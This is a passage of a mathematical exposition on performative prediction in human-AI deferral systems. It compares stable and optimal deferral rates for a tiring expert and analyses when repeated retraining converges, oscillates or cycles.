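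Suppose the system handles 10,000 cases a day and the stable policy sends 5,333 of them to the expert. If the designer sends 100 of these to the machine instead, the number of errors on those 100 barely changes, since the machine and the expert would each get about 23 wrong. But the expert's error rate on her remaining 5,233 cases falls by a quarter of a percentage point, which removes about 13 errors a day.

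For any k, the stable rate is 0.8/(1 + 2k) and the optimal rate is 0.8/(1 + 4k), as long as both lie between 0 and 1. The stable policy would therefore be optimal for an expert who reacted half as strongly. If the expert improves with practice, k is negative and the stable policy defers too little instead of too much.

### What the logs show

A designer who runs the stable policy will find nothing wrong with it. The expert errs on 23.3% of her cases, refitting to the log gives a deferral rate of 53.3% again, and the predicted error matches the actual error. The designer could use the same log to estimate the error at a deferral rate of 40%, and would get 18.3%, which is worse than the present 17.9%. This estimate is too high because it assumes that the expert would err just as often with a quarter less work. The actual error at that rate would be 17.0%.

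Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that the data at a stable point "do not refute the optimality of the model". They compare stable points to echo chambers, where what people hear never challenges what they believe.

Refitting the optimal policy, by contrast, increases the total error. In its log, the expert errs on 20% of her cases and the machine on nearly 30% of the hardest cases it keeps, so deferring more cases seems better. Refitting gives a deferral rate of 60% and a predicted error of 16%. If the designer deploys that rate, the expert's error rate rises to 25% and the total to 19%.

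Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a designer can check stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting the best model to it and comparing the two. No such check exists for optimality, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once deployed. For a deferral policy, even the stability check is incomplete. On the deferred cases, the designer has both the expert's answers and the machine's predictions, and can tell whether the machine should handle some of those cases instead. On the cases the machine handled, the designer has no expert answers and can't tell whether more should have been deferred. The running example avoids this problem by assuming the expert has the same error rate on every case.

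### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models under three conditions. The response map must have sensitivity ε: the data distributions that two models produce differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. They measure the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting the probability moved times how far it moves. The loss must change by at most L for each unit of change in a data point. The loss must also be γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upward in the parameters at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ². Then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

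‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

To prove the bound, let Δ be the distance between the stable and optimal models. On the stable model's data, the stable model has the lowest loss, and by strong convexity the optimal model's loss is higher by at least (γ/2)Δ². The optimal model's loss on its own data is at most LεΔ lower than on the stable model's data. It must be at least (γ/2)Δ² lower, because this loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data. So (γ/2)Δ² ≤ LεΔ, and dividing by Δ gives Δ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

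In the running example, let z be 1 if the expert errs on a deferred case and 0 if she doesn't. The loss is then (1 − d)²/4 + d · z. Her probability of error changes by 0.25 per unit of d, so ε = 0.25. The loss changes by d per unit of z, and d is at most 1, so L = 1. The second derivative with respect to d is 0.5, so γ = 0.5. The bound on the gap is therefore 2 · 1 · 0.25/0.5 = 1, which rules nothing out because all deferral rates lie between 0 and 1. The actual gap is 0.13.

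No proof could give a better bound from the same three numbers, because ε measures the size of the expert's reaction but not its direction. Consider a trainee who errs on 49% of cases when she sees very few, and whose error rate would fall by 25 points if she saw them all. Her sensitivity is also 0.25, but her stable deferral rate is 4% and her optimal rate is 100%, a gap of 0.96. The theorem has to hold for her as well as for the tiring expert. It becomes useful when reactions are weak. With k = 0.01, it puts the two rates within 4 points of each other, and the real gap is 1.5 points.

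Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that the bound is often empty in this way. They prove that, even with a strongly convex loss, the only stable model can have the highest performative risk, by an arbitrarily large margin. Their proof uses an abstract loss, but a deferral system can behave in the same way. Suppose a trainee's error rate is 50% if she sees no cases and falls linearly to 10% if she sees them all, so that h(d) = 0.5 − 0.4d. The total error is then 0.25 − 0.15d². The only stable policy never defers, and its 25% error is the highest possible, while deferring every case gives 10%. Repeated retraining leads to this stable policy, and because it defers nothing, its log contains no answers from her that could show what she might have learned.

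Miller and colleagues also give a condition under which the performative risk is convex, so a designer who keeps adjusting the policy in the direction that lowers the error will reach the optimum. The condition is ε ≤ γ/(2β), where β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data. It applies when the response map meets a technical requirement, which straight-line responses like h(d) do. In the running example, β = 1 and the threshold is 0.25. The tiring expert is exactly at the threshold, and her curve has a clear minimum at 40%. The trainee with a slope of −0.4 is beyond it, and her curve bends downward.

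Better optimisation does not close the gap between the two policies. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes this gap as a property of the problem that does not depend on the algorithm. A designer who replaces full refits with small gradient steps on the same logs still moves toward 53.3%. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) concludes that retraining does not reliably find optimal models.

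### Which policy a designer should want

If the goal is to make as few errors as possible, the optimal policy is the right target by definition, and Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it typically more desirable than the stable policy. In the running example, with 10,000 cases a day, it makes 89 fewer errors than the stable policy, and the expert reviews 1,333 fewer cases.

The case for stability is mainly practical. A designer can look for a stable policy by retraining, without knowing how the expert reacts. Finding the optimal policy usually requires exploring the response map, and confirming that it is optimal requires comparing every policy on the data that policy produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, value stability because it ends the loop in which designers keep updating a model that no longer fits the data it produces.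 A designer who looks at a stable policy's data has no reason to change the policy. The optimal deferral policy is not stable, so an engineer who refits it to the data it produces will raise the deferral rate from 40% to 60%.

The designer needs only a rough estimate of k to improve on the stable policy, at least when a straight line describes the expert well. If the designer estimates k and sets the rate to 0.8/(1 + 4k), the resulting policy beats the stable one for any estimate between half and twice the true value, that is, between 0.125 and 0.5.

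Moving from the stable to the optimal policy shifts 13.3% of all cases from the expert to the machine. In a hospital, those patients would face an error rate of 26.7% instead of 23.3%, while the expert's error rate on the harder cases she keeps would fall from 23.3% to 20%. A patient moved to the machine could fairly object that the expert, with her lighter workload, would read the scan better. No patient has that complaint under the stable policy, which sends each case to whichever reader is better under current conditions. The optimal policy gives some patients a higher error rate to reduce total errors, because all patients share the expert's attention. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining may settle on a stable point that is unfair as well as suboptimal. Here the stable policy's extra errors fall on the hardest cases, so fairness doesn't clearly favour either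 policy.

Another objection to optimality is that its advantage can come from influencing people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in performative risk into learning (fitting the current data better) and steering (moving the data to where the loss is lower). Going from the stable to the optimal deferral policy worsens the fit to current data by 0.4 points but gains 1.3 points from steering.

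Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin shows that steering the outcome can favor an inaccurate forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Overstating the chance of heads reduces the error because it makes the coin more predictable.

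Steering a tired expert means lightening her workload, which she would probably welcome. But a deferral policy also includes the messages she sees. In the Serengeti experiment, people did better when they saw a note that the model had deferred the photograph. If the note works by making people more careful, the policy with the lowest performative risk might attach it to photographs on which the model was confident. Performative risk counts only errors, so a designer who wants the note to be true has to impose that as a separate constraint.

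## When repeated retraining converges

A designer who deferred 80% of cases, expected 9% error and got 25% would normally refit the system to its log. In the running example with k = 0.25, the expert errs on 30% of her cases in that log, so the formula 1 − 2h gives a new deferral rate of 40%. With the lighter load she errs on 20%, and the next refit raises the rate to 60%. Further refits give 50%, 55% and 52.5%, approaching the stable rate of 53.3%. The designer reaches it without estimating k. If the expert reacts strongly enough, however, the rate swings back and forth and never settles.

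### The routine and the size of the reaction

Perdomo and colleagues call this routine repeated risk minimization. The designer deploys a model θₜ, collects the data it produces, fits the best model to those data alone, and deploys the result:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the model θ′ that minimises DPR(θ, θ′)

A performatively stable model is one that the retraining map G returns unchanged. In the running example the map is

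G(d) = 1 − 2h(d) = 0.8 − 2kd

and the designer defers nothing if the result is negative.

Whether the routine settles depends on the response map's sensitivity ε, the limit on how far the data move when the model does. For every two models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. For a variable that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the expert erred, it is the difference between the two error rates. In the running example, that difference is k times the difference between the two deferral rates, so ε equals k.

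An expert whose accuracy drops suddenly at some load has no finite ε, because a tiny change in the policy can then change the data a lot. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that such jumps arise whenever people act by comparing a prediction with a threshold, as when physicians treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a certain level.

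### The theorem and its proof

The convergence theorem needs two properties of the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex, as in the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. It must also be β-jointly smooth, which means that its gradient with respect to the model changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data point or in the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under these conditions

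‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is less than one, and retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model.

The proof of the inequality compares the results of retraining after two models, θ and θ′. Retraining after θ gives G(θ), the model with the lowest loss on θ's data, and G(θ′) is defined the same way for θ′. Let Δ be the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′). The proof bounds the slope of the loss on θ's data at G(θ′) from above and below.

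The slope at G(θ′) is at least γΔ, because G(θ′) lies a distance Δ from the minimum of this loss, and the slope of a strongly convex function grows by at least γ per unit of distance from its minimum.

The slope is also at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. On the data of θ′, the slope at G(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) minimizes the loss there. (If the minimum is at the edge of the allowed range, the loss can only rise moving inwards, and the argument still holds.) The two losses differ only in their data. Sensitivity keeps the two sets of data within ε‖θ − θ′‖ of each other, and smoothness lets the slope change by at most β per unit of that distance.

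So γΔ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality. Now let θ′ be a stable model. Retraining does not change it, so each round multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ. There can't be two stable models, since retraining would have to bring them closer together without changing either. At least one exists by Banach's fixed-point theorem. The steps between successive models shrink by a constant factor, so the sequence has a limit, and retraining does not change that limit.

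The running example has γ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the threshold is k = 0.5. With k = 0.25, retraining turns the rates 80% and 40% into 40% and 60%. On the answers the expert gave at the 80% rate, the slope of the loss at 60% is 0.3 − (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.1. The lower bound on this slope, γΔ, is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the upper bound is 1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Both bounds equal the slope, so retraining shrinks the distance to the stable rate by exactly the theorem's factor, here 2k.

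The distance shrinks by a constant factor each round, which mathematicians call a linear rate. With k = 0.25 it halves every round, and the designer comes within one percentage point of 53.3% after five retrainings. With k = 0.45 each round removes a tenth of the distance, and the same precision takes 35 retrainings, or almost three years at one a month. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no better general rate is possible for retraining on the latest data, by constructing a problem in which the distance shrinks no faster than the theorem guarantees.

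Convergence does not guarantee a good policy. The trainee whose error rate falls from 50% to 10% as she sees more cases has a sensitivity of 0.4, which is below the threshold. Each retraining therefore multiplies the deferral rate by 0.8, taking it from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%, and eventually toward zero. Total error rises from 15.4% to 18.9%, 21.1% and 22.5%, and eventually toward 25%, even though each refit is the best possible fit to its log.

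### What goes wrong without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues show that all three conditions are necessary, with one counterexample for each.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the reaction is. "Performative Prediction" gives an example with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals εθ, and β and ε are positive. The loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. A positive θ makes y positive, so the best fit is −1, which makes y negative and moves the best fit to 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 unless it starts at 0, the only stable point. A deferral system behaves in the same way if the machine is equally likely to err on every case. If that probability is 20%, the total error is 0.2(1 − d) + d · h, where d is the share of cases deferred and h is the expert's error rate. This is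 linear in d for any given h, so retraining defers everything when the expert errs on less than 20% of her cases and nothing when she errs on more.

Without smoothness, repeated retraining can fail to converge because the loss can have a kink. The counterexample adds a strongly convex term, (γ/2)(θ − 1)², to a hinge, C · max(−1, yθ), with C very large and y again equal to ε times the deployed θ. Starting at θ = 2, the outcome is 2ε, and retraining moves θ down to −1/(2ε), where yθ reaches −1. The outcome is then −1/2, and retraining moves θ back up to 2, so the cycle repeats. The gradient jumps at the kink, so a small change in the data can move the best fit a long way.

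When the loss has both properties but ε reaches γ/β, retraining can fail to converge. Take the squared loss (y − θ)², where β = γ, and suppose the outcome is 1 + εθ, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, this adds 1 to θ every round, and no stable point exists. Above 1, a stable point exists, but retraining from any other starting value moves θ away from it without bound.

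The zero-one loss that defines a deferral system is neither smooth nor strongly convex in a rejector's parameters. The running example satisfies both conditions only because it averages over a continuum of cases and has a single parameter, d. A designer who trains a neural network can't apply the theorem directly. Khorsandi and colleagues use a variant that requires the loss to be convex in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error meets this condition even for a neural network, but their theorem also requires the set of possible prediction functions to be convex.

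### Three experts

The table follows the deferral rate through repeated retraining for three experts.

| Retraining | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 41.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 30.1% |
| 4 | 55% | 60% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 20% | 27.3% |
| 12 | 53.3% | 60% | 68.8% |
| 13 | 53.3% | 20% | 0% |

At k = 0.5 the rate alternates between 60% and 20% forever. The total error alternates with it between 28% and 20%, averaging 24%, which is hardly better than the machine alone. The stable rate of 40% would give a total error of 21%.

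At k = 0.6 the sequence starts less than four points from its stable rate of 36.4%, and each swing is 1.2 times as wide as the one before. After the twelfth retraining the expert receives 68.8% of all cases and errs on slightly more than half of them. The machine would do at least as well on every case, so the thirteenth retraining defers nothing. The next log contains no answers from the expert, so the designer cannot learn from it that she would again err on about one case in ten with a light load. Deferring nothing is not a stable policy, since her true accuracy under it would justify deferring 80% of cases.

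Both values of k are above 0.4, so an expert who received every case would do worse than a coin flip. That makes the straight line implausible at high loads, but convergence near a stable rate depends only on how steeply her error rate rises there. For example, an expert could err on 10% of her cases at any deferral rate up to 30%, after which her error rate rises steadily to 40% at a deferral rate of 80%. The slope over that range is 0.6, and the range includes the stable deferral rate of 52.7%. Retraining moves away from that stable rate even though she always does better than a coin flip.

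### Near-tied cases

The threshold is 0.5 because the machine's error probability runs evenly from 0 to 0.5. If it runs evenly from 0 to w instead, it reaches h at the point h/w along the line, so the best deferral rate is 1 − h/w. Each additional percentage point in the expert's error rate then moves 1/w percentage points of all cases from her to the machine, so retraining converges if k is below w.

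A better machine therefore makes the loop less stable. Suppose the expert with k = 0.25, whose deferral rate settled at 53.3%, instead works with a machine whose error probability never exceeds 20%. The 10% error rate from the pilot then leads to a deferral rate of 50%. At that load her error rate is 22.5%, which is higher than the machine's error probability on any case, so the first retraining ends deferral altogether.

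This happens because most cases are now close to a tie between machine and expert, so a small change in the estimate of h moves many cases across the threshold. Who answers a near-tied case hardly matters for that case, but each deferred case still takes up the expert's time. For machines whose errors are spread unevenly, the same calculation replaces 1/w with the density of cases at the threshold. This density is the share of all cases per unit of machine error probability. Retraining converges near the stable rate if k times the density is below one.

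Repeated retraining is fragile here in the same cases where deferral helps little. With w = 0.2, the stable rate is 22.2% and gives a total error of 9.5%, against 10% for the machine alone. A designer in this position could lose far more by repeatedly retraining to the best fit than deferral could gain.

### Moving part of the way

Nothing obliges the designer to adopt each refit in full. Suppose the designer moves only halfway from the current rate to the refitted one. For k = 0.6 the update becomes

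d → ½d + ½(0.8 − 1.2d) = 0.4 − 0.1d

The rate goes from 40% to 36% and then to 36.4%, where it stays. With the same expert, full retraining produced ever wider swings, but partial retraining settles after two rounds. In general, moving a share s of the way multiplies the distance to the stable rate by 1 − s(1 + 2k), so retraining converges as long as s is below 2/(1 + 2k). Half steps converge for any k below 1.5.

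Partial updating is the same here as repeated gradient descent, in which the designer takes one gradient step on the current data and redeploys. At the current rate d, the slope of the loss is h(d) − (1 − d)/2, which is half the gap between d and the refitted rate G(d). A gradient step of size η therefore moves the rate η/2 of the way to G(d), so a half step corresponds to η = 1.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent converges if ε is below γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)). In the running example with half steps, this means k below 0.13. In their simulation of a bank whose loan applicants adjust three of ten features to lower their predicted risk, gradient descent converged at the smaller sensitivities they tried, even though none of these met the condition. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, raised the limit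 to γ/β for suitably small steps. They also showed that at or above γ/β gradient descent can fail to converge whatever the step sizes.

That last result is consistent with the success of half steps at k = 0.6 because the two cases differ in the direction of the reaction, which ε ignores. In the counterexample where the outcome is 1 + εθ, raising θ raises the outcome, so each retraining moves θ further in the same direction, and a smaller step only slows this down. A tiring expert reacts in the opposite direction. Deferring to her more makes her perform worse, which favors deferring less, so retraining fails by overshooting, and smaller steps fix this.

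Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, accounts for the direction of the model's effect on outcomes. He assumes that the average outcome is a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, plus b times the model's prediction, where b can be positive or negative. Retraining with squared loss and a penalty of strength δ on the size of the predictions then converges if and only if |b| is below 1 + δ. The result extends to any retraining whose best fit is a constant plus a multiple of the deployed model. The running example has this form, with constant 0.8 and b = −2k, so without a penalty the condition is again that k is below 0.5. For small stochastic gradient steps, Hardt requires only that b be below 1 + δ, however negative it is. Because b is always negative for an expert who tires, small enough steps converge for any k.

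A penalty also helps full retraining converge, but it changes the deferral rate that retraining converges to. If the designer adds (δ/4)d² to the loss, the refitted rate becomes (0.8 − 2kd)/(1 + δ). With k = 0.6 and δ = 1, retraining converges to 25% instead of 36.4%. Hardt treats this shift as a distortion to undo by rescaling. For an expert who tires, the shift helps, because the stable policy defers too much. With δ = 2k, retraining always converges to the performatively optimal rate, 0.8/(1 + 4k), but choosing this δ requires knowing k. A smaller penalty leads to a rate between the stable and the optimal one, but retraining converges only if δ is above 2k − 1.

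Hardt also proves that two retrainings are enough to compute the stable point, whether or not the sequence converges. In the diverging sequence for k = 0.6, the rate moves from 40% to 32% and then to 41.6%. The second move is −1.2 times the first, so b = −1.2. The stable rate is (0.32 + 1.2 × 0.40)/(1 + 1.2) = 36.4%, and the designer can go directly to it. The calculation fails if the expert also drifts between rounds for other reasons, because the two moves mix her reaction with the drift. It also divides one small difference by another, so it is very sensitive to noise.

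The paper's main result does not apply to deferral rates. Hardt shows that suitably penalised retraining finds the direction of the stable signal even when the model's own influence is far larger. On a video platform, such retraining would rank videos by quality even if most viewing followed the platform's own recommendations. A single deferral rate involves no ranking, so only its level matters.

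Training on older data has a similar damping effect. Khorsandi and colleagues fit each new model to the equally weighted data of the last two rounds. Under their conditions on predictions, this raises the limit on their counterpart of εβ/γ from 1 to about 1.15. In simulated credit scoring, it cut the change in loss after each deployment by nearly half. The gain is larger in the running example, where the refitted rate becomes 0.8 − k(dₜ + dₜ₋₁) and converges for any k below 1, twice the limit for retraining on the latest round alone. Older data is a disadvantage when the expert changes for reasons unrelated to the policy. Mou and colleagues delayed the feedback to their rejector by up to ten steps and note that a stale outcome misrepresents a drifting expert, whereas occasional noisy or missing outcomes average out.

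When experts react strongly, a stable model is harder to find if it has many parameters. For any k, a designer who controls a single rate can find the stable one by bisection, which means deploying a rate, checking whether the refit lies above or below it, and narrowing the interval. For models with many parameters, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just above the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and a linear response. Up to and including the threshold, Farina and Perdomo's method can find a stable model efficiently by averaging a suitable mixture of models.

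### Learning from a finite log

So far we have assumed that the designer knows the expert's error rate exactly, but a real log holds a limited number of answers, so the designer can only estimate it. Perdomo and colleagues show that, with enough data in every round, retraining still comes close to the stable model with high probability, provided ε is below γ/(2β), half the earlier threshold. The amount of data their result requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each data point. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed that exponential growth for methods that take a small gradient step on each new example.

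Suppose that in the running example k = 0.25 and each round yields 1,000 deferred cases with known labels. The estimate of h then has a standard error of 1.3 points. The formula 1 − 2h doubles this error, and part of it carries over into later rounds, so the deferral rate fluctuates around 53.3% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. With 100 cases per round the standard deviation is 9.8 points, so a designer could see the rate go from 45% to 62% even though nothing in the system has changed. The fluctuations also grow as k approaches the threshold. At k = 0.45 the standard deviation with 1,000 cases is 6.6 points. Half steps also help here, cutting the standard deviation at k = 0.25 from 3.1 points to 1.4.

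A designer must also decide how often to redeploy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare updating the live model after every example with collecting many examples between deployments. In their experiments, the first method converged faster when the reaction to the model was weak, and the second did better when it was strong. The second method also requires far fewer deployments, which matters if analysts have to get used to a new caseload each time.

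A deferral policy also determines how much the designer learns. With 10,000 cases a day, deferring about 53.3% yields 5,333 expert answers, deferring 5% yields 500, and deferring none yields no answers. The designer may also miss the machine's errors on cases that aren't deferred. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a system learns how far to trust a language model's stated confidence from human reviews, which arrive late and only for the cases it deferred.

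Research on deferral systems that learn during deployment addresses this through deliberate exploration. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) requires a positive exploration rate whenever the learner sees feedback only for the action it chose. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the system can request an expert's answer without having to adopt it, so exploring takes the expert's time but need not add errors.

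Exploration keeps some expert decisions in the log, but it does not make retraining converge. Suppose the designer of the k = 0.6 system always sends at least 1% of cases to the expert. After the thirteenth retraining she handles only that 1% and errs on 10.6% of it, so the next refit raises the deferral rate to 79%. Under that load she does no better than chance, and the following refit drops the rate back to 1%. The total error alternates between 25% and at least 40% for as long as the designer keeps retraining in full.

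## When retraining cycles and no single stable policy exists

Every expert discussed so far has had at least one stable policy, even where full retraining moved away from it. An expert whose accuracy drops suddenly may have no stable policy.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that makes a single prediction θ, between 0 and 1, of an outcome y, with loss (y − θ)². The outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when θ is lower. If the designer deploys θ = 1, the outcome is 0 and the best fit is θ = 0. Deploying θ = 0 makes the outcome 1, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with a loss of 1 each time. No prediction is stable, because the best fit always lies on the other side of ½. A performatively optimal prediction still exists at θ = ½, where the loss is ¼.

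### Where sudden changes come from

In this example, a tiny change in θ near ½ flips the outcome. Deferral systems can produce such jumps too, because they route cases by comparing a score with a threshold.

A small shift in the threshold usually reassigns only a few cases, so the expert's workload changes smoothly. But it can reassign many cases if they share the same score. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* uses a fixed number of levels for a language model's stated confidence. If the stated confidence is 80% on a fifth of all cases, moving the threshold across that level changes the deferral rate by 20 percentage points.

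People can also change how they work abruptly. A fraud analyst might read every alert in full when she can finish them all by the end of her shift, and judge alerts by the amount of money alone once she can't.

### An expert with a breaking point

Suppose the expert in the running example errs on 10% of her cases at any deferral rate up to 50%, and on 40% at any higher rate. If she errs on 10%, the best deferral rate is 80%, but at that rate she errs on 40%. If she errs on 40%, the best rate is 20%, but at that rate she errs on 10%. A stable rate would have to be one of these two, so none exists, and retraining alternates between them. The total error alternates between 33% and 18%, averaging 25.5%, which is slightly worse than the machine alone.

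The optimal deferral rate is 50%, which gives a total error of 11.25%. Up to that rate, the expert does better than the machine on each additional case. Just above it, the total error jumps to 26.25%, so a designer who isn't sure where the jump occurs might prefer to defer 45% of cases, which gives a total error of 12.1%.

A real expert's accuracy would more likely fall steeply over a range of workloads than at a single point. Suppose her error rate climbs evenly from 10% to 40% as the deferral rate goes from 50% to 55%. A stable deferral rate now exists at 52.3%, with a total error of 18.2%. But each retraining multiplies any small deviation from that rate by 12, so within a few rounds the designer is again alternating between 80% and 20%.

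Half steps made retraining converge for the expert with k = 0.6, but for the expert with the sudden drop they only narrow the cycle. The refitted rate is always 20% or 80%, never near 50%, so a designer who always moves a fixed share of the way toward the refitted policy keeps crossing the edge. Fitting each new policy to all the data, weighting every round equally, works better because each new round changes the average less than the one before. In the table, all three designers start from the pilot.

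| Round | Refit to latest round | Half steps | Refit to all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% | 56% |
| 6 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Long-run average error | 25.5% | 20.5% | 18.75% |

In the last column, the designer sets the rate from the expert's average error rate over all rounds, including the pilot. When fewer than half of the rounds have used a rate above 50%, this average is below 25%, and the next rate is above 50%. When more than half have, the next rate is below 50%. The rates therefore approach 50%, and about half of them continue to be slightly above it.

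### Regret and stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo's main theorem explains what the last column converges to. It uses the idea of regret from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a sequence of decisions and learn from each result. In round t, the designer deploys a policy θₜ and sees data zₜ. After T rounds,

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

The first sum is the designer's total loss, and the second is the total loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T whatever the data, so that its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

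A mixture assigns a probability to each policy in a set, and the designer draws one of them at random each time. The mixture is performatively stable if no single policy would have a lower expected loss on the data that the mixture produces. Its stability gap is how much lower the best single policy's expected loss would be on those data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a designer runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm on a bounded loss for T rounds and then draws uniformly from the T deployed policies, the expected stability gap is at most Regret/T. The theorem holds for any response map, including discontinuous ones.

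The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary single policy θ*. The mixture's disadvantage is the expected loss of θₜ minus that of θ*, both on data that θₜ produces, averaged over rounds. The designer sees only the loss on the data zₜ that arrived. But the algorithm fixes θₜ before zₜ arrives, so the observed loss equals the expected loss on average in every round. The disadvantage is therefore, on average, the observed loss of the deployed policies minus that of θ*, averaged over rounds, which is at most Regret/T. This holds even when the expert reacts, because no-regret algorithms keep their guarantee against an opponent who sees θₜ before choosing the data.

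When the loss is γ-strongly convex, fitting to all past data is a no-regret algorithm, with regret of at most (G²/2γ)(ln T + 1) after T rounds, where G is an upper bound on the slope of the loss. In the running example, the average regret over the first twelve rounds, counting the pilot, is therefore at most 4.6 points. It is actually 2.1 points, because the total error averages 20.8% and the best single rate would have averaged 18.75% on the same answers.

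For the expert with the breaking point, the stability gap of any mixture of deferral rates is

gap = average of [ 0.15 · |d − 0.5| + (d − 0.5)²/4 ] + 0.09 · (q − 0.5)²

where q is the probability of a rate above 50%. The gap is small only if nearly all the rates are close to 50% and about half of them are above it. It is never exactly zero, because a designer who always deferred exactly 50% would have q = 0. Farina and Perdomo prove in a second paper that this can happen in general: the gap can come as close to zero as one likes without any mixture reaching it.

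The limiting mixture spends half its rounds at 50%, with an error of 11.25%, and half just above, with an error of 26.25%. Its average error of 18.75% is lower than the cycle's 25.5% but far above the optimum. In the pooled log, the expert errs on 25% of her cases. This equals the machine's error probability on the next case in line for deferral at a rate of 50%, so refitting gives 50% again. The predicted error of always deferring 50% is also 18.75%, but that prediction includes answers she gave when overloaded. At a steady 50%, the total error would be 11.25%. Regret has the same flaw, since it compares policies using the answers the expert gave and ignores how she would have answered under another policy.

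A designer could find the better policy by sorting the log by workload instead of pooling all the rounds. Experts err 10% of the time in rounds at 50% workload and 40% of the time in rounds just above that. The log of a single stable policy would not show this contrast, because it would contain only one workload.

In the example from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable mixture is also optimal. Starting from 1, repeatedly fitting to all past outcomes gives the predictions 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, which approach ½. A prediction just below ½ has only a slightly higher loss than ½ in that example, whereas with the overloaded expert, a deferral rate just above the threshold raises the loss by 15 points.

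### Drawing a policy at random for a real expert

In the theorem, people respond to the policy the designer has drawn, not to the mixture as a whole, so it matters how the designer draws it. Suppose the designer picks between deferral rates of 50% and 51% separately for every case. The expert then receives 50.5% of the cases every day, which is past her breaking point, and the total error is 26.3%. To get the mixture's 18.75%, the designer must draw one rate for a whole day or week, so that she has some manageable periods and some overloaded ones. She would have good reason to object, since the overloaded periods help neither her nor the cases.

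The expert might also adapt to the mixture of policies, for instance by hurrying on quiet days because she expects a busy one. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on the whole history of policies. Their weaker guarantee for this case is that no single policy would have done better on the data that the sequence produced. The designer cannot use it to predict what would happen if the same policies came in another order.

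The extension to several designers may be more useful in practice. An analyst could receive alerts from a fraud system and a money-laundering system, each retrained separately, so that her accuracy on one depends on the load from the other. Earlier convergence results required the square root of the sum of the systems' squared reaction factors εβ/γ to be below 1. Four systems that share one expert fail this condition if each has a factor of 0.5. With no-regret algorithms, the sequence of joint policies is stable in the same averaged sense for any number of systems.

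Other assumptions suit deferral less well. To fit a policy to all past data, the designer must know what each alternative policy would have lost on those data, but a deferral log lacks the expert answers needed to work this out for policies that defer more. The exploring algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* can handle the missing answers, but its regret grows in general as T^(2/3). Its guarantee covers experts whose reliability changes over time only if those changes are fixed before the algorithm makes its random choices, so it doesn't cover an expert who reacts to those choices.

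In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2020) calculate how much such missing knowledge can slow learning. In their model, a machine advises a human, who then decides. The human may have information that the machine lacks, and the machine can't observe what the human would have done with different advice. Even if the human follows a fixed rule, the machine's worst-case regret over T rounds is at least proportional to √(TN), where N is the number of policies it chooses among. The rounds needed for a given average regret therefore grow in proportion to N. If both sides could share all their information, the rounds would grow only with the logarithm of N. They also show that faster learning is possible when human and machine can learn independently, an assumption they find implicit in much of the existing literature.

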